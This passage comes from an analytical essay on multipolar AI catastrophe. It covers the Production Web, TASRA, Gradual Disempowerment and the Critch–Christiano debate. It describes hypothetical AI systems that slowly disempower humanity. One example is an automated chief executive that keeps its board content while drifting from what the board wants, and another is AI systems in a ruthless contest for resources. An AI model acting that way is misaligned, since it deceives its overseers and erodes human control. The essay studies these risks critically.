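4. **Willful indifference:** they anticipated harm and allowed it as a side effect of profit or influence.
5. **Criminal weaponization:** criminals intend the harm.
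6. **State weaponization:** a state intends it.

The Production Web illustrates the first type, and Critch and Russell count the 2010 flash crash as a real example. In a smaller story, a feedback loop affects a single group. Employers use a free prediction algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those rejected can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse.

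Critch and Russell retell the Production Web without the term RAAP and make two changes. The companies now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status instead of just maximizing production, and their software learned this mixture by imitating human business leaders. The ending is also less certain. At best, people manage a shutdown and endure decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine, and at worst they fight the companies or die before they can organize a defence.

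Critch and Russell cite fossil fuels and tobacco to make the threat from a whole industry more believable. People built both industries and then found them very hard to regulate. These examples show that an industry can resist control for decades, but they don't show that it would have done so no matter who ran it.

TASRA offers more practical proposals for reducing the danger than the 2021 essay does. Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and to make companies account for their computing resources as they account for money. They also call for institutions that monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and check whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the "algorithmic economy". A company audit could miss a self-contained web of trade that no single company had planned. Critch and Russell warn that rules adopted in only a few places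 may just move harmful algorithms elsewhere, which is the problem governments face in version 1c.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that TASRA does not sort catastrophes by how many humans take part in causing them, and does not explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of everyone. TASRA's stories and conclusion mention extinction, but a wave of unemployment and the end of humanity can fall into the same category.

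### Gradual Disempowerment: why people matter to the system

Competitive pressure alone can't explain why the Production Web would be fatal, because firms have competed for centuries and consumers have often benefited. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of what AI might change. Its co-author David Krueger also wrote ARCHES with Critch.

They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these systems could not run without people. A coffee drinker can buy coffee because thousands of people grow, ship and brew it, and because the drinker has money, mainly from doing useful work. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century. If AI replaces that labour, people no longer receive money by default through wages, and companies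 have less reason to produce what people want.

TASRA makes the economic part of this argument, that once the web is closed, its companies have no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being. Risk type 2b in ARCHES rests on a similar idea. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to politics and culture. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' cooperation less, much as oil-rich states can neglect voters whose taxes they don't need. If AI runs its policing, the government also has less to fear from public protests.

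Kulveit and colleagues also explain why using one institution to fix problems in another may fail. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The payments would make up for lost wages, but citizens who once supported the state would now depend on it, giving it economic power over them. It would then matter more that the state serve their interests, just as they were losing influence over it.

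The outcome may not look like a disaster at first, because people could stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities that AI systems can use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to extinction and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

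They do suggest ways to track the process, such as measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These measurements would partly answer Uesato's request for evidence, because they could show that people were losing influence, but it would take further work to distinguish the control loop from other causes.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge Critch's work, but their paper is not simply a continuation of it. They cite ARCHES, TASRA and Critch's 2024 essay on why he works in healthtech, the use of AI in health care. They quote TASRA's summary of the Production Web and say that it "matches ours". They do not cite the 2021 essay, and their argument does not depend on it or on the term RAAP. They also draw on Alexander's "ascended economy" and on economists who had studied how AI might replace labour.

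*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the paper together with a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event makes it collapse. It points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is doubtful because AI development needs investors, chip factories and a reliable electricity supply, which a society in serious trouble might not provide. The doubt applies more to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which economic and political structures erode. Relative disempowerment can happen during a boom, while investment and chip production continue. People would have to act to interrupt it while their own lives still seemed to be improving.

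## Whether aligned AI systems would prevent these failures

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, saw the Production Web as a story of ordinary misalignment because its companies end up killing the people who own them. In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Kosoy argued that the management software and the automated businesses fail their own users and owners. Kosoy thought real multipolar problems could arise if systems that each serve a different user left everyone worse off, or if a safe system had to compete with unsafe ones already in use. But Kosoy did not find either problem highlighted in Critch's stories.

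Paul Christiano made the same objection in more detail. He argued that competition explains why firms produce a lot but doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. A firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use its earnings for their benefit. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as other systems work to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't just explain to the board where things were heading.

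### The board that stops checking

Critch answered with a story about that board. At first, the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its course. The meetings slow the company down while its rivals speed up, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without them more and more often. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it.

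Critch called this a bargaining failure, meaning that the parties fail to agree to avoid an outcome they all dislike. He admitted he should have used the phrase more often in the original stories. He also pointed to antitrust law, which restricts deals between competing companies.

Christiano replied that this chief executive is misaligned because it keeps the board content with each decision while drifting further from what the board wants. He would expect this behavior if alignment research made no progress. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check every day. He called such cases "central example[s]" of what alignment research tries to prevent.

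Another commenter suggested that the two men were imagining different meetings. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned at first, and the board is giving up something easy to get. If each correction takes much of the effort that training did, Christiano's description fits better.

The board story shows how competition can lead people to accept a system that serves them badly. It doesn't show well-aligned systems causing a disaster, because the directors trade away alignment. Critch came close to accepting this later in the thread, when he wrote that the problem is "failing to cooperate on alignment" and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought this meant they broadly agreed.

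They still disagreed about how well companies would align their systems on their own. Christiano saw a conflict between the story, in which companies deploy systems that ruin them, and Critch's view that commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. Critch replied that companies will make their systems reliable enough to gain an advantage over competitors, but that keeping humans alive in a world of such systems requires a higher standard. Christiano doubted that companies would reach even a safe level of single/single alignment, since many customers would be happy with a system that only appeared to do a good job.

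### Alignment as a degree

Part of the dispute was about the word "aligned". Critch thought Christiano was using it as a yes/no property, whereas he meant a degree. He considered it dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1, for the same reason as in his earlier sum about a million delegated decisions:

$$1^{1{,}000{,}000} = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

At 99.99% safety per decision, the chance of avoiding catastrophe every time is practically zero.

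The sum assumes that nothing repairs a mistake before the next one occurs. Critch recognized that Christiano might reject this assumption and believe in a "basin of convergence", a region around perfect alignment in which a system keeps becoming better aligned. A system inside the basin would notice that it was drifting and ask its owners to correct it. Critch doubted that the basin was wide, and that anyone could define it without knowing what other parties would demand in negotiations.

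Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but said the story was dangerous precisely to the extent that its systems were misaligned. The calculation doesn't refute him, because a system's degree of alignment differs from its chance of avoiding an irreversible error in each decision. A score of 0.9999 could describe a system that makes many small mistakes and corrects them all. But the calculation does show that being "almost aligned" doesn't guarantee safety when errors are permanent and decisions are very numerous.

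One commenter described how small imperfections in two AI systems could interact. Each system gives 90% of its weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and training has taught both to settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless contest for resources, the systems could make the Earth uninhabitable even though both are mostly aligned. The commenter added that a system built to do what people would approve of on reflection would avoid that contest, because people wouldn't approve of it. The example is closer to what Critch needed than the board story, but it assumes that the contest is the only equilibrium.

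### How fast would ruthless competitors win?

Critch feared that organizations whose only plan is to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also want other things, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano thought the resource-seeking organizations would win "very, very slowly", and gave a numerical example about saving.

Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owner saves. Almost everyone saves 99%, but you save 95% and spend the rest on living well. When the economy as a whole has grown 10,000-fold, your wealth has grown by a factor of

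$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99} \approx 6{,}900$$

You have kept 6,900/10,000, or about 69%, of your original share of the world's wealth. Christiano said the share would fall by about half, but under this formula that would require growth of about 28 million-fold. Either way, you are thousands of times richer and have lost only part of your influence, which supports his point. He added that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that war would redistribute wealth much faster than differences in saving would.

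The example works because the gap between 95% and 99% is small. Christiano put the current global savings rate at only 25%. Someone who kept saving at that rate while the rest of the economy saved 99% would end up about ten times richer, but with roughly 0.1% of their original share. They might live comfortably, but they would have very little influence over the economy, and they could struggle to afford land or food if prices rose more than tenfold. Christiano's conclusion therefore requires people who care about human welfare to invest nearly as much as those who don't. He thought they could, because a small fraction of their initial wealth would pay for a rapidly rising quality of life for everyone.

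Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run. He worried about the early period, which he illustrated with two competing cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency and power develops within A. It makes A more productive, but too gradually to alarm the leaders of either side. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up. The AI systems in this story are aligned with the members of the subcultures, who are misaligned with humanity's survival.

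When Christiano asked why the subculture would win, Critch said that the easiest way for B to gain influence is often to invest in the subculture or copy it. Each copy adds another power-seeking group, and these groups can cooperate more easily than A and B can because they share simple values. He was drawing on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, that groups with unified values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

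Christiano accepted that a subculture would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but he did not accept that it would get that far. He asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China both have widget industries. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the firm that gave them away. Selling the methods would also be better for the United States. Christiano therefore asked why the two industries would cooperate with each other better than the two countries do.

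Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. He thinks the parts of a company that bargain best will be fast and simple, which will make them less attached to human survival, and that they will gradually take over the rest. But any two profit-seeking firms would make a deal that benefits both, whatever their owners valued. His reply doesn't identify a form of cooperation that only power-seekers can use, and without one it is unclear why the subculture would spread.

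### Honest advisers

If aligned AI systems are very capable, their owners could ask them to solve the bargaining problem. Kosoy made this argument about research priorities, saying that given single/single alignment, people could delegate the design of cooperative AI to the systems they already have. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it assigned some probability to others doing the same. Kosoy thought the question needed much more research, but found it plausible that solving alignment would be enough.

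Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the long-term consequences of AI, applied the idea to governments. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in annual output, and China more than $14 trillion. The AI and chip industries were even more concentrated. So only a handful of parties would have to agree, and they could accept heavy safety burdens while staying ahead of everyone else. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would learn that an unregulated race was likely to kill them along with everyone else.

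Shulman compared the two powers' position to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders fear for their own lives, rather than to climate change, where much of the harm falls on other people. He accepted that the two powers might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that his argument would weaken if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. But he thought reasonably effective alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

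Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on control of their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover of the world at no more than about 3%. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

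Another participant tested Shulman's argument with a version of the Flash War in which nobody lies. Each country's AI concludes that an automatic threat of retaliation is the country's best strategy, and persuades its leaders to adopt it. The systems are poor at bargaining, and the threats set off a war that ends in extinction or permanent collapse. Shulman replied that leaders would be unlikely to hand over such decisions completely to incompetent systems, and that AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal should be able to forecast the danger. The participant was less sure, since leaders who had seen a system excel at other tasks might wrongly assume it was good at this one.

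Shulman's argument therefore depends on advisers being right as well as honest, and on leaders acting on their advice in time. Critch's two cultures fail earlier, because the change is too gradual to make their leaders meet. An AI that reliably predicted slow changes would remove much of that difficulty. If it could only report a disaster already under way, the warning might come after the leaders had lost the power to act.

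### Which problem to work on

A week after Critch's essay, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), an account of a possible catastrophe that he called similar to Critch's in many ways. Critch's story emphasizes poor coordination, and Christiano's emphasizes poor alignment. Rohin Shah, who covered both in the Alignment Newsletter, thought each story was plausible only if both coordination and alignment were poor, and that largely fixing either problem would make the disaster unlikely.

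Shah still leaned towards alignment as the better use of an additional technical researcher, but he expected a person's own interests to matter more than the difference between the fields. Critch strongly agreed about the importance of interests. He said he was not asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change jobs, but he wanted newcomers to spread out because almost everyone worried about extinction was working on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment either. He argued that a field takes years to grow, so early work could make a large difference even if companies invested heavily later.

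Shah's position conflicts with Critch's claim that alignment is not enough. If good alignment alone would make the stories unlikely, coordination research is valuable mainly in case alignment falls short. That is still a strong reason to do it, since neither Shah nor Christiano was confident that alignment would succeed.

### Critch's forecast in 2024

By October 2024 Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He thought there was an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would arrive before the end of 2029, and he did not expect debate to change his mind about that date.

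| Outcome | Critch's probability | When he expected most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out | 35% | Before 2030 (28 percentage points) |
| Humanity keeps control at first, then gradually cedes it and dies out | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 percentage points) |
| Humanity survives | 15% | |

The second row is an additional risk, which arises only if humanity survives the first. On these figures, if humanity kept control of its first AGI systems, it would still have a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out later. In that case, Critch expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

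These numbers can't be compared exactly with those of 2021, because the earlier 10% was a minimum and losing control of an early system doesn't necessarily mean that a single power takes over the world. But sudden loss of control had become a much larger part of his total. He wrote little about it in the post because he thought the effective altruism community no longer neglected it.

Critch's explanation of the gradual route also changed. In his 2021 account, every board wished the others would stop. In 2024 he gave a central role to "successionism", his name for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some people might accept this because they care only about their own goals, others because they think humanity deserves to end or regard AI systems as its children. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it until they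 died too. Talking to hundreds of colleagues had convinced him that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already accepted being replaced.

This gives Critch a better answer to Christiano than the board did. An AI system can obey a successionist perfectly and still help to end humanity, so no drift is necessary. But he now has to explain how a small minority would defeat everybody else. One commenter on the post observed that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, and thought it would be harder for them to agree that the danger was real and on what to do about it. Shulman's governments would also have strong reason to restrain people whose plans would kill them. Critch's percentages come from his own conversations, and what developers say about humanity's future may not reliably predict what they would do.

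### From bargaining theory to healthcare

Critch had studied multipolar risk through programs that read each other's code, then through video game environments that included caretaking relationships, but by 2024 he had turned to business. He divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, and industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. He described his aim as "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", reasoning that if the second group stays rich and influential, it will lobby for policies that keep people alive.

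Critch chose healthcare partly because an advance in it by China or the United States would alarm the other country less than an advance in weapons, or in education and entertainment, which can carry propaganda. Developers of medical AI also have to work out how it can care for people while respecting their informed consent. With Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay, he founded HealthcareAgents.com, which uses AI to gather patients' records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments. He still spent one to one and a half days a week on the problem of controlling AI.

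Readers asked how people could keep this influence over regulation once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they could not, and would have to keep some power to avoid extinction. The plan is therefore a way to defend influence that people already have. Its weak point is that automation could remove people's incomes, a problem Kulveit and colleagues identified in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Hospitals depend on patients, insurers or governments that can pay, so healthcare would lose its customers just when Critch's plan requires it to be powerful.

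### Did the field neglect these questions?

During the 2021 exchange, Critch predicted that researchers concerned with extinction would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years, or until 2024 to 2026. One of his reasons was Christiano's scepticism about the research Critch recommended. In October 2024 Critch still thought the effective altruism community was not taking the gradual route to extinction seriously enough, though he was not a neutral judge of his own prediction.

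Attention grew after that. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025, as did *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI. In August 2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organizations interact. The Australian government paid for the work. They also note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries back, substantially expanded its treatment of AI agents and found that interactions between them add further risks.

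Reid and colleagues sort deployments of AI agents by who can impose rules. A company can redesign an internal system that processes insurance claims because it controls every agent. In a marketplace shared by several companies, each company depends on rules they have agreed on. On the open internet, there is no central authority, and some failures appear only across whole populations of agents. This is close to Critch's argument that fixing one system or company may not stop a harmful process. However, Reid and colleagues exclude cases where the people behind the agents break the agreed rules, so they leave out much of the rivalry that drives the Production Web.

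The forecast looks right for its first three years but less clearly so by the fifth. Publications are an imperfect measure because alignment research grew over the same period, and neglect in Critch's sense depends on how much work the problem requires. A better test would compare what funders spent on alignment and multi-agent research, and measure how much of the multi-agent work dealt with extinction rather than everyday business failures.

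### Two tests of bargaining in 2026

The company boards in Critch's story want everyone to slow down but will not do it alone. A company that stops by itself can lose its position to rivals that carry on, so the story suggests that unilateral promises to pause would be fragile. The AI developer Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, but one company's decision isn't enough to show that competition was the only cause.

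In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. These rivals said in public what Critch's directors only wish in private. That makes an agreement easier to start, because each of them knows that the others claim to want one. But backing a call is easy and binds nobody. A real agreement would need terms, a way to check compliance, and probably a government to enforce it, given the antitrust problem Critch raised in 2021.

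Together, the two events fit Critch's account of the boards better than the idea that companies restrain themselves. They are weaker evidence against Shulman, because he relied on governments with trustworthy and highly capable AI advisers to force a slowdown, not on companies volunteering for one.
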